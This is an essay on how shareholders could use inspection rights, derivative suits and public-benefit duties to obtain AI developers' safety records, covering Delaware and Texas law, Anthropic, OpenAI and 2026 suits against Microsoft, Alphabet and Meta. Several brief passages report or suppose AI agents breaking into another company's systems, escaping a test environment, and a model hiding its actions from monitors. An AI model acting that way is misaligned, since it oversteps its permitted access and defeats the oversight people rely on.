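- A Michigan court allowed discovery by relying on the exceptions.
- New York's *In re EverQuote Inc. Sec. Litig* quotes an earlier ruling in that state that the stay doesn't apply there.

The US Supreme Court agreed in 2021 to decide the question in a case about Pivotal Software. According to Pomerantz, a plaintiffs' firm, a federal judge had dismissed one suit against Pivotal while plaintiffs in a parallel state suit were seeking the company's documents. But the parties settled before the justices could rule.

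The question matters less than it used to because many companies' charters now require Securities Act claims to be brought in federal court. Delaware's Supreme Court approved such clauses in 2020. Cornerstone Research counted 53 Securities Act suits in state courts in 2019, including those with a parallel federal case, and only two in the first half of 2026. SpaceX's terms may go further and send investors' securities claims to individual arbitration.

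### AI-related suits so far

Consultants who track AI-related securities suits use different definitions, so their totals don't match.

| Count | Period | Suits | Categories closest to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRA's *AI-related securities litigation* (2026) | 2021 to March 2026 | 87 | 24 on risk disclosures and 25 on AI limitations or failures, with 8 in both |
| Shah and colleagues | 2020 to 2025 | 51 | 18 on undisclosed risks or limitations, 6 on algorithm failures |
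| Cornerstone Research | 2020 to June 2026 | 72 | 4 on autonomous vehicles |

The number is probably rising. Cornerstone Research found 15 in the first half of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025. A separate count by the consultancy NERA, which Alston & Bird (2026) summarise, had passed its 2025 total by midyear. An August 2026 suit against Microsoft was filed too late to be included in any of these figures.

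None of the three counts includes a figure for suits about safety. CRA counts 41 of the 87 suits as alleging hidden risks or failures, but many of these concern commercial problems. Reddit's investors, for instance, alleged that it had played down the traffic it was losing to Google's AI summaries. The largest category, with 67 suits, concerns demand for AI products and the money companies could make from them. Thirty-seven suits allege AI washing, or exaggerating what a company's AI can do.

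Most published examples of suits about physical safety involve self-driving vehicles and security equipment. One of the most relevant was against Evolv, which makes AI weapons scanners. Shareholders alleged that the public version of an outside report on its scanners differed from a private version, and that Evolv had hidden its role in shaping the public one. A frontier developer could face the same accusation if it influenced what an independent evaluator published about a dangerous model.

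Even less information is available about how many suits have reached discovery. Shah and colleagues say that "several" cases filed in 2022 and 2023 were in discovery or awaiting a ruling on whether investors could sue as a group (class certification). They identified eight settlements, with a median of about $4 million. A settlement doesn't show that the plaintiffs saw internal documents, since companies also settle before discovery. In a smaller sample, Law360 (2025) examined nine dismissal rulings and found AI suits no more likely to survive than other securities suits. Judges had dismissed at least part of the complaint in all nine.

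A suit can fail even after discovery. Rhode Island's pension fund sued Boeing over its statements about aircraft safety, and the case went far enough for the investors' expert to write a full report on damages. In July 2026 the Fourth Circuit reversed the trial judge's decision to certify a class, because the investors hadn't explained how they would calculate their losses in a way that matched their theory of the fraud. If the case ends there, the public may never see most of the documents Boeing produced.

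## Which AI developers' shareholders can use these routes

A SpaceX shareholder may have to bring a securities fraud claim alone before private arbitrators, while an Alphabet shareholder can still join a class action in federal court. Shareholders' rights differ mainly because each state sets its own limits on what a company can put in its bylaws. Six of the eight companies below are incorporated in Delaware.

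| Company | Charter | Shares | Who controls the vote | Inspection law | Minimum holding for a derivative suit | Forum for an oversight suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Delaware | Listed | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Section 220 | None | Delaware courts, or others if the bylaws allow |
| Microsoft | Washington | Listed | Nobody | Washington's corporation statute | None | Usually state or federal courts in Washington |
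| Meta | Delaware | Listed | Mark Zuckerberg | Section 220 | None | As for Alphabet |
| Amazon | Delaware | Listed | Nobody | Section 220 | None | As for Alphabet |
| Nvidia | Delaware | Listed | Nobody | Section 220 | None | As for Alphabet |
| Anthropic | Delaware | Listed | Seven founders; a trust elects most directors | Section 220 | None, but $2 million of stock for a suit over its public benefit duty | As for Alphabet |
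| SpaceX (xAI) | Texas | Listed | Elon Musk | Texas' corporation statute | 3% | Texas Business Court |
| OpenAI | Delaware | Private | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board | Section 220 | None, but 2% for a suit over its public benefit duty | As for Alphabet |

At the Delaware companies, a shareholder needs only one share to make an inspection demand or start a derivative suit. A controlling founder can't take these rights away but does make them less useful, because a shareholder who finds something worrying in the minutes can't win a vote to replace the directors. Founders' control also attracts suits. In October 2026 Meta announced that it would pay a dividend of non-voting stock, which helps Zuckerberg keep control. A stockholder challenged the plan in the Court of Chancery within a week, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026).

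Microsoft's shareholders have somewhat weaker inspection rights. Washington's statute lets a shareholder with a proper purpose see accounting records and excerpts from board minutes, but it doesn't list the presentations and reports that directors receive among the records open to inspection. Washington's law on suits against directors is closer to Delaware's, since the state's Supreme Court adopted Delaware's approach to demand futility in 2009.

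Shareholders of the big investors can't use these rights to inspect a developer's own files, because a minority stake doesn't make the developer a subsidiary. Amazon, for example, has agreed to cap its stake in Anthropic at 12%, as Rijo reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). But if Amazon's managers gave its board a paper on Anthropic's safety record before a vote to invest more, an Amazon shareholder with a credible basis could ask for that paper.

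### SpaceX and Texas' Senate Bill 29

Texas passed Senate Bill 29 in May 2025, the year after SpaceX moved its charter there. The law lets a listed company require shareholders to own up to 3% of its shares before bringing a derivative suit, and SpaceX set its threshold at the full 3%. SpaceX was worth $1.77 trillion at its offering price, so a plaintiff would need about $53 billion of stock. The company raised $75 billion in the offering, so someone would have had to buy about 70% of the shares on sale to qualify. Letting shareholders pool their holdings would help only if very large institutions joined.

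A shareholder who reached 3% would still have to ask the board to sue before filing a derivative suit, because Texas has no exception for demand futility. For listed companies, Senate Bill 29 also protects directors unless their breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's legal powers, or a knowing violation of law. Delaware treats deliberately ignoring a known duty as bad faith, but a Texas judge might or might not treat it as intentional misconduct.

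In Texas, inspection is easier to get than a derivative suit, but narrower than in Delaware. A shareholder of a Texas company must have held shares for six months or own at least 5% of the company. Under the six-month rule, people who bought in SpaceX's June 2026 offering could first qualify in December. Senate Bill 29 excludes emails, texts and social media posts from inspection unless they put a corporate action into effect. Shareholders might therefore be able to inspect a group chat in which directors approved the release of an xAI model, but not one in which they worried about it afterwards.

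The law also lets a listed company refuse a demand if it reasonably decides that the demand is connected with a derivative suit the shareholder has brought or is expected to bring. Delaware's judges encourage shareholders to inspect records before suing, but in Texas doing so gives the company a reason to refuse. A SpaceX shareholder would do better to say they want the records to value their shares or decide how to vote, if that is true.

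### Where SpaceX sends other claims

SpaceX's bylaws also cover securities suits. In Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026), Mohsen Manesh, a law professor at the University of Oregon, explains that the bylaws send every shareholder dispute to the Texas Business Court and require arbitration only for those the court can't hear. The court can't hear claims under the Securities Exchange Act, which include ordinary securities fraud, because federal law reserves them for federal courts, so those claims go to arbitration.

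| Claim | Where it goes | Main limit on shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed oversight | Texas Business Court | The 3% holding |
| False or misleading prospectus, under the Securities Act | Texas Business Court | No class action, even against the banks that sold the shares |
| Securities fraud, under the Exchange Act | Arbitration | No class action |

An investor may have to lose a court case before arbitration can begin. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the law firm Ballard Spahr's blog, a dispute goes to arbitration only after a court rules, in a final judgment that cannot be appealed, that the Business Court lacks exclusive jurisdiction over it.

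The arbitration would look a lot like a federal lawsuit. Manesh notes that SpaceX copied the pleading and discovery limits of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, and requires a transcript and a reasoned decision. An investor whose claim met those pleading requirements could therefore still get internal emails about safety. But arbitration is normally private, so outsiders would probably see far fewer of those emails than in a court case.

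The ban on class actions matters more than the change of forum. Suppose SpaceX misled investors about the safety tests on an xAI model, and 50,000 people each lost $10,000 when the truth came out. If proving the fraud costs $1 million in lawyers and experts, none of them would bring a claim alone, but a class action for $500 million would easily attract lawyers. A pension fund that lost $50 million might bring its own claim. If it won, the result wouldn't bind SpaceX in anyone else's case, but the bylaws pause similar claims while the first proceeds, and the result would give some idea of what the other claims are worth.

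### The SEC's change of policy

Until recently, the SEC kept clauses like these out of public offerings. A company can't sell shares until the SEC declares its registration statement effective, and SEC staff wouldn't speed up that step for a company that forced its shareholders to arbitrate. In the *Consumer Finance Monitor* article, a Ballard Spahr lawyer writes that a client had to remove its clause for this reason about thirty years ago.

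In September 2025 the SEC announced that it would no longer hold up an offering because of such an arbitration clause. It reasoned that the Federal Arbitration Act generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements unless Congress has clearly said otherwise, and that its job was to make sure companies disclosed these clauses. It took no position on whether any particular clause was valid.

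Companies usually defend these clauses by saying they make disputes cheaper and more predictable, and they make a similar case for moving to Texas. Mayer Brown (2026) quotes Coinbase's chief legal officer, who complained of "unpredictable outcomes" in Delaware's Chancery Court when the company moved to Texas. These are fair concerns for a company that attracts weak suits, but a 3% threshold blocks strong suits as effectively as weak ones.

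Manesh doesn't think the high threshold is incidental, because SpaceX's chief executive controls the company and is often a defendant in derivative suits. SpaceX warned investors in its prospectus that the bylaws could raise their costs and discourage suits against the company's directors and officers.

Several parts of the scheme are open to challenge:

- People who buy shares on an exchange may not have agreed to arbitrate in any meaningful sense.
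- The ban on class actions applies even in court, where the Federal Arbitration Act doesn't protect it. The few courts that have considered such a ban outside arbitration have disagreed.
- SpaceX chose Texas' arbitration statute, which allows a fuller appeal than the federal one, but a federal court might apply the federal statute anyway.

The class-action ban seems most open to challenge for claims about the prospectus, because those claims stay in court and the Securities Act doesn't let investors waive its protections. The 3% threshold is probably more secure, since a Texas statute expressly allows it. If the threshold survives, almost no shareholder could bring an oversight suit, even if the courts struck down much of the rest of SpaceX's scheme.

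### What Delaware forbids

A Delaware company couldn't copy all of this. Section 115 of Delaware's corporation statute lets a company require that internal corporate claims, including oversight suits, be brought only in Delaware's courts. But the statute forbids charters and bylaws from barring these claims from Delaware's courts, so they can't require arbitration instead.

Whether companies can require arbitration of federal securities claims is less settled. A 2025 amendment, Section 115(c), lets a company choose the forum for shareholder claims that relate to its business but aren't internal, as long as at least one court in Delaware with jurisdiction remains available. A plain reading would rule out mandatory arbitration, because an arbitration panel isn't a court in Delaware. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration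 Clauses* (2026) argues that the law allows it, partly because the text never mentions arbitration. Even if the plain reading is right, a company could argue that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides the state's ban.

### Anthropic's trust and founders

Manesh expected Anthropic's offering to show whether other companies would follow SpaceX. Anthropic listed as a Delaware company, so its public shareholders have the right to inspect records under Section 220 and to bring an oversight suit with a single share, but they have very little voting power.

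Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two bodies with more power than the public shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to be financially disinterested, elects and removes a majority of the board. The seven founders hold, through their own company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither the trust's stock nor the founders' special share pays anything.

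Anthropic's trust fills three of the seven board seats directly and nominates the seventh director, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which summarises Associated Press reporting. Nobody can appoint or remove the seventh director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. The usual summary, that the trust elects four of the seven directors, omits this condition. The newsletter thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

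The founders' share was a late addition. Legal 500 compared seven drafts and found that Anthropic's first left control with the trust. The share has no expiry date, but it lapses if the founders' voting company has fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row and a 450-day transition then ends, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Until then, any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

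The trust may make Anthropic's directors harder to sue. To show demand futility on a board of seven, a plaintiff must disqualify four directors. At a company like Meta, the plaintiff can argue that directors depend on the founder who can remove them. Anthropic's founders can't remove the directors the trust elects, so the plaintiff would need other evidence that those directors can't judge the case fairly, such as personal ties or their own likely liability.

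Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members in late October 2026 as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Unless the committee hardly ever met, its existence makes it very hard to claim that the board had no system for overseeing safety, so a plaintiff would have to argue that the board ignored a warning.

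Suppose inspected board papers show that Narasimhan, Liddell, and the two founders on the board, Dario and Daniela Amodei, received a report of a dangerous fault and knowingly let an illegal release go ahead. Those four of the seven directors would be just enough for a shareholder to sue without the board's consent. If only the committee members, Narasimhan and Liddell, had received the report, the shareholder would be two directors short of that threshold.

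The trust could learn much more than any public shareholder. The directors it elects can inspect more records than stockholders can, possibly including raw test results. The trust could probably also make its own Section 220 demand, because it is a stockholder and checking whether a director deserves to keep a seat is closely related to its power to elect directors. Asking its directors would be simpler, though. What the trust learned might not become public.

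Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School worry about giving this much power to guardians of a company's mission. Fortune (2026), which reports on their paper, counts only three companies that have ever let such guardians override investors. It says that one arrangement failed spectacularly and another, OpenAI's, has already broken down once. Fried and Reiter focus on the risk to investors, but their concern also matters to anyone relying on the trust as a substitute for shareholder oversight.

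### Suing a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, but the people affected can't.

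Plaintiffs in such a suit must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. At a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less than 2%. Anthropic was expected to list at about $1.5 trillion, so 2% would have been about $30 billion. Rao's *Form 4* (2026) reports that the company's finance chief sold stock at around $90 a share, and at that price $2 million is about 22,000 shares. A pension fund can easily hold that many, but most individual investors can't. The trust can't qualify with its own share, which is far below 2% and has no market value.

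The duty seems as if it should close the gap between protecting investors and protecting the public. In the earlier example of a model released too soon, it would require directors of a public benefit corporation to weigh the expected $10 billion loss to outsiders.

They don't have to give it any particular weight, though. Delaware's statute protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and disinterested and at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Minutes recording a serious discussion of the danger to outsiders would probably be enough. A plaintiff would have a much better case if the minutes showed that the board had discussed only revenue and the launch date.

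The directors would also be unlikely to pay damages. Unless they have a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise, a failure to balance doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty under the usual charter clause that protects directors from paying. The plaintiff could more realistically seek a court order, such as one that makes the board reconsider a release.

A small shareholder may still be able to investigate whether a board failed to balance competing interests. The $2 million minimum applies to suing, not inspecting, and since the AmerisourceBergen ruling, a shareholder with a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing needn't show that a suit would succeed. But a judge could refuse a shareholder who wanted the records only to bring a balancing suit and didn't own enough stock to bring one.

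There are few precedents for this. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva as listed public benefit corporations, all much smaller than the AI developers. None of them is likely to have faced a dispute over how much danger to humanity a profitable product can justify.

### The benefit report

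Stockholders of a public benefit corporation don't need a lawsuit to get some information. At least every two years, the company must send them a statement covering:

- the objectives the board has set for promoting the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects;
- the standards the board has adopted to measure progress;
- factual information on how well the company has met the objectives, based on those standards;
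- an assessment of its success.

The statute doesn't require an outside audit or publication, but the charter or bylaws can. At a company with as many shareholders as Anthropic, the statement will become public in practice.

The statement's main weakness is that the board chooses its own standards. If the board measures success by the number of safety papers published, the statement could be accurate and favourable without mentioning a failed test. Shareholders can still compare the statement with other evidence. If Anthropic's board told stockholders that every major model had completed a set of safety tests, and an incident report later showed that one hadn't, a shareholder could cite that contradiction in an inspection demand.

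### OpenAI's private investors and employees

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Section 220 applies to private Delaware companies too, so anyone who owns OpenAI stock starts with the same statutory list of records as an Alphabet shareholder. An employee who holds only unexercised options or unvested stock awards doesn't own stock yet, so has no right to inspect.

Private companies often ask investors and employees to waive their inspection rights. Large investors may agree in return for a contractual right to regular accounts or a seat at board meetings. The standard agreement that employees sign to receive their shares may also include a waiver. Delaware courts expect such waivers to be clear. In 2021 the Delaware Supreme Court held sophisticated investors who had lawyers to their advance waiver of a different statutory right, the right to have a court value their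 shares after a merger. That reasoning could support enforcing a venture fund's inspection waiver, but it applies less well to an engineer who had no chance to negotiate.

OpenAI doesn't publish its agreements with investors and staff, so outsiders can't tell how many people have waived their inspection rights. Those who haven't may still be reluctant to use them. A current employee would have to make a formal demand, under oath, against their own employer. Microsoft, which held roughly 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring, has enough stock to bring a balancing suit, but it sells products built on OpenAI's models, so it would have little reason to publicise their dangers.

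A listing would give many more people these rights. OpenAI said on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, but that "it may be a while", as quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A few days earlier, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had said OpenAI's filing would probably be public by the time Anthropic priced its shares. If OpenAI lists as a Delaware company, people who buy on the exchange won't have signed an employee or investor waiver, and $2 million of stock will be enough to bring a balancing suit. If it moves to Texas first, it could adopt SpaceX's 3% ownership threshold for derivative suits.

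## What shareholders have asked of AI developers and their investors so far

Between June and November 2026, shareholders of Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta filed a series of suits against their companies' leaders. Most of the suits that mention AI are about copyright or disappointing sales, and the one most closely related to physical and mental harm is about social media. The plaintiffs have yet to prove any of these allegations.

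| Company and plaintiff | Court and date | Main allegations | Did an inspection come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Eric Anderson | Federal court in Seattle, 30 June | Directors let Microsoft train AI illegally on copyrighted works and misled shareholders | Apparently not |
| Microsoft: investors in a securities suit | Federal court in Washington state, August | Executives praised Microsoft's AI while it broke copyright law and fell behind competitors | Not required |
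| Microsoft: three investors | Washington state court, 21 September | Leaders approved a deal with Inflection AI to rescue two insiders' investments | Not known |
| Microsoft: a shareholder seeking records | Reported 22 September | Possible insider trading, overpriced buybacks and misuse of copyrighted works | This is the inspection suit |
| Alphabet: an Oklahoma police pension fund | Federal court in northern California, reported 24 September | Directors ignored years of privacy violations | Not known |
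| Alphabet: Phil Rosen | Federal court in San Jose, 11 November | Leaders built AI on pirated works and people's voiceprints | Not known |
| Meta: Matt Eisner | Federal court in northern California, 17 November | Leaders misled investors about children's safety | Not known |

### Microsoft

Anderson's lawyers, Swope, Bottini and Arnzen, set out the copyright case in their *Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2026). Microsoft said in its 2024 proxy statement, the document a company sends shareholders before its annual vote, that it trained AI in line with global copyright laws. Authors had been suing Microsoft since 2023, and nearly 400 newspaper publishers joined them in June 2026. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup had ruled in a case against Anthropic that training on lawfully acquired books could be legal but that keeping millions of pirated ones was not protected. Anderson calls this ruling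 a red flag and says Microsoft's directors let unlawful training continue.

Anderson's evidence about the directors is weak. The proxy statements say the board "maintains direct oversight over AI strategy risk" and that one of its committees gets regular updates on AI from managers. He infers that directors who supervised a $13 billion investment in OpenAI must have known, or recklessly ignored, that its training data included pirated books. But a board can approve an investment that large without being told where the training text came from.

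He names only public sources: company filings, earnings calls, press reports and other people's lawsuits. Even the most private item, an email in which chief executive Satya Nadella complained about the AI assistant Copilot, comes from a *Wall Street Journal* article. The directors presumably knew about the copyright suits, but they could argue, as Illumina's directors did, that the law was unsettled.

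Anderson wants damages paid to Microsoft, the return of some executive pay, and a system for reporting copyright problems to the board. He also says the proxy statements violated Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act, which bars misleading proxy statements. He alleges only a lack of reasonable care for that claim, so he doesn't have to show scienter. The claim also lets him bring the case in federal court. As of 31 August, ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that tracks AI copyright cases, listed his suit and one by Vladimir Gusinsky under a single name, *In re Microsoft Stockholder Derivative Litigation*.

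The September records suit might supply some of what Anderson lacks. According to Adlin (2026), the shareholder wants internal records to investigate "apparent wrongdoing", and the suspected misconduct overlaps heavily with Anderson's complaint. At Microsoft, the request for documents reached court after the derivative suits, although Delaware's judges recommend requesting records first. Even if the shareholder wins, the records produced might not include the presentations directors saw, because Washington's inspection statute is narrower than Delaware's.

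The securities suits mostly concern financial matters. A Michigan pension fund led the first, in June, after a 10% one-day fall in Microsoft's shares erased about $357 billion of market value. The fund claimed that Microsoft had hidden slowing growth in its cloud business and the cost of its AI infrastructure, according to The Standard's *Microsoft sued by shareholders over expenses, cloud business, AI* (2026). Microsoft called the claims "without merit". Labaton Keller Sucharow became lead counsel for the class on 8 September, according to the firm's *In re Microsoft Corporation Securities Litigation* (2026). The August suit added allegations about copyright violations and the OpenAI partnership, according to Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy*.

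The Inflection suit accuses Microsoft's leaders of favouring insiders. *Microsoft Heads Face Derivative Action Over Inflection AI Deal* (Adlin, 2026) reports the claim that the company licensed Inflection's technology in March 2024 to bail out Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates and Microsoft director Reid Hoffman, whose investments in the start-up had done badly. The suit isn't about safety, but if it reaches discovery, it could show how closely Microsoft examined an AI developer before paying it.

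### Alphabet

Rosen's 74-page complaint names 13 directors and executives, including Sundar Pichai and the two founders. It alleges breach of fiduciary duty, unjust enrichment and misleading proxy statements, according to *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training* (Rijo, 2026). Rosen says Alphabet overpaid when it spent $169.6 billion on its own shares between April 2023 and November 2025, because investors didn't know the legal risk in its AI models. Alphabet had not responded in court by 29 November.

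Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) reports Rosen's allegations that Google trained models on pirated datasets and extracted voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of hours of speech without the written consent Illinois law requires. As part of his evidence, he says Google conceded in 2022 that it had trained its image generator Imagen on one of the disputed datasets. Eslinger (2026) quotes his claim that the board ignored red flags while a "tidal wave of litigation" built up.

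Rosen and Anderson both say, in almost identical sentences, that they expect substantial further evidence after "a reasonable opportunity for discovery". They share a law firm, Bottini & Bottini, which also represents Rosen in a *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) against Apple's leaders. ABA Journal's *Big Tech companies facing new wave of lawsuits over copyright and AI* describes similar suits at Adobe. The number of copyright suits may therefore partly reflect how easy it is to repeat the method of finding a company that authors or artists have already sued and accusing its directors of ignoring those suits. Its weakness is that a derivative plaintiff can't use discovery to show demand futility.

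The pension fund's suit seems to have a firmer basis, though it isn't about AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System Sues Alphabet Directors* (2026), the fund calls privacy mission-critical for Alphabet and lists many years of penalties, including more than $2 billion in costs from actions by state attorneys general. The fund says the board and its audit committee provided only the appearance of oversight. A series of official penalties makes it easier to argue that directors knew the company kept breaking the law, and no AI developer yet has a comparable record of safety penalties.

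Alphabet's shareholders have inspected company records before suing. The *Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025), from an earlier case over the company's antitrust problems, lists a Section 220 investigation as a step before the derivative suit.

### Meta and young users

Of these, Eisner's complaint comes closest to a case about harm to people. The 656-page complaint targets Mark Zuckerberg and 25 others. Eisner accuses them of misleading investors about children's safety, according to Playtech.ro's *Mark Zuckerberg, dat în judecată de un acționar Meta* (2026), which relays reporting by Forbes. Berg reports that Eisner also alleges they ignored "predatory criminal activity" and deliberately designed the platforms to addict teenagers. Eisner wants corrective statements and a ban on holding Meta's annual meeting until shareholders have them.

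The internal evidence includes research on Instagram's "like" counts. Eisner alleges that Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, left it to users to hide the counts even though research indicated that removing them reduced harmful social comparison. It isn't clear how Eisner got this research. It may have come from the whistleblower's leak that McRitchie also relied on, or from a trial that state attorneys general brought against Meta in August 2026.

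In little more than a week, that trial produced substantial evidence about the safety of Meta's young users. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026) describes an internal document showing that only 1.8% of teenagers used a "Take a Break" feature that Mosseri had promoted. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that internal research found young users having harmful experiences far more often than Meta disclosed. KTVU's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (2026) reports that the states also had documents showing that Meta's lawyers changed a report on teen safety. Mosseri denied that this was a cover-up.

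The states' settlement with Meta still needed the judge's approval when the company agreed to it. According to National Law Review, the settlement would let an outside auditor examine much of Meta's internal information and report directly to the states. That is far more access than a shareholder could expect from an inspection.

Eisner still has to describe the harm as a loss to investors or to Meta. A judge dismissed his similar 2024 suit because he hadn't shown that the alleged omissions caused an economic loss. The $17 billion settlement helps him show such a loss, and he now also claims that Meta overpaid for its own shares. His experience suggests that a shareholder with evidence of danger may have to wait for someone else to make the company pay for the harm.

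### Subjects missing from these suits

According to the complaints and press reports, none of these suits is about a developer losing control of a model, a dangerous capability such as help with biological weapons, or the AI agent incidents of 2026. But there may be other suits, and a board may already have received a private inspection demand about its agents.

Share ownership is part of the explanation. OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, has no public shareholders, and Anthropic had none until 19 November. A derivative plaintiff must have held shares at the time of the alleged wrong, so people who first bought Anthropic's stock at the listing generally can't sue on its behalf over the summer's incidents, though they could sue over a later one.

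That doesn't explain the silence at Alphabet and Meta, which were already listed when they disclosed similar incidents. A better explanation is that plaintiffs' lawyers have three advantages in copyright cases that they mostly lack in AI safety cases. Copyright law is binding and carries large damages. Authors, musicians and publishers have already investigated and sued. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which Rosen cites, shows how much a violation can cost. If an agent escapes from a test environment but does little damage, the company has almost nothing to recover.

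Shareholders have also sued over delayed AI releases. Bot Mutiny mentions a proposed class action accusing Alphabet of misleading investors about when it would launch Gemini 3.5 Pro. If a developer had delayed a model because of poor safety test results, a suit like this could bring those results into discovery, even though the plaintiffs were complaining about the delay. Such a suit could also make executives more reluctant to postpone a launch they had promised.

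Shareholders can raise a subject much more cheaply by putting a proposal on the company's ballot. In 2024 Microsoft's shareholders voted on proposals about AI's legal liabilities and the sources of its training data. The board opposed the proposals, saying its existing policies and reports made them unnecessary. Anderson now alleges that the proxy statement in which the board gave this answer misled shareholders about Microsoft's training data. A proposal for a report on loss of control would also produce a dated, public and probably bland answer from the board.

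### What the investors' boards may know

Microsoft's board probably knows more about OpenAI than any other outside investor's board. According to Anderson's complaint, Microsoft built a supercomputing system for OpenAI and valued its 27% stake at $135 billion in October 2025. It also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft's 2023 proxy statement says the board and managers discuss the "investments, partnerships, capital requirements, and risks" of major initiatives such as AI. This suggests the directors heard about OpenAI as a business partner, but not that they saw its safety tests.

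Some of Microsoft's internal planning became public in May 2026, when Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft went to trial. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that target from early 2023 planning documents disclosed by the court. Nadella testified that the investments had "worked out well because we took the risk". The planning documents may never have gone to the board, and they became public through an opponent's lawsuit, not a shareholder's inspection.

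Nvidia joined the same Anthropic partnership as Microsoft, and Amazon is one of Anthropic's large investors. Both also sell to AI developers, so I expect their board papers to cover revenue, supply and dependence on a few customers more than how models behave. Google builds frontier models itself, so Alphabet's directors may see safety results for those models, which would make them better able to judge another developer's claims.

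If a developer's agents misbehaved on computers rented from a cloud company that had invested in it, the cloud company's security engineers might notice before its board knew. As with the researcher's memo at the imaginary developer, shareholders would have difficulty inspecting the engineers' notes unless the notes reached the directors.

### Reaching a developer's records through an investor

An investor's shareholders can rarely inspect an AI developer's own files, because a minority stake, even Microsoft's 27% of OpenAI, doesn't make the developer a subsidiary. A contractual right to receive information wouldn't do so by itself either.

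Shareholders can more easily obtain the investor's own papers about the deal. In *Amalgamated Bank v. Yahoo! Inc.* (Laster, 2016), a bank that owned Yahoo stock wanted to investigate how the company had hired and then fired its chief operating officer, Henrique de Castro. After a trial, the Delaware Court of Chancery ordered Yahoo to produce some of the documents. Buying a stake in a developer is likewise a specific decision with its own papers. The 2025 amendments came after this case, but they still allow access to minutes and to materials given to directors in connection with a vote.

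Suppose a listed Delaware cloud company owns 10% of an AI developer, and the cloud company's board votes to invest another $5 billion. Managers give the directors a 40-page paper, two pages of which summarise a confidential test report from the developer. According to the report, the developer's newest model sometimes hides its actions from monitors.

| Record | Could the cloud company's shareholder inspect it? |
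|---|---|
| Minutes of the vote | Yes, with a credible basis and a relevant purpose |
| The 40-page paper | Yes on the same terms, but perhaps with redactions |
| The full test report, held by the deal team | Only by showing a compelling need |
| The developer's raw test results | Almost certainly not |

If the shareholder's stated purpose is only to find out whether the cloud company overpaid, the company might black out the two pages on safety as unrelated. The shareholder should therefore ask what the directors knew about the developer's legal and safety risks. The company would probably also point to its confidentiality agreement with the developer. That agreement might justify strict limits on sharing the pages, but it shouldn't automatically keep them from the shareholder, who never signed it.

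Finding a credible basis would be harder, because investing in a risky developer is an ordinary business decision, even if the directors read the two pages first. The shareholder would need evidence of something worse, such as a director who personally owned part of the developer, or directors who knew that it was breaking the law with the cloud company's help. The Inflection plaintiffs allege the first kind of problem and Anderson alleges the second. But both suits concern Microsoft, which falls under Washington's narrower statute, and that statute might not cover the 40-page paper.
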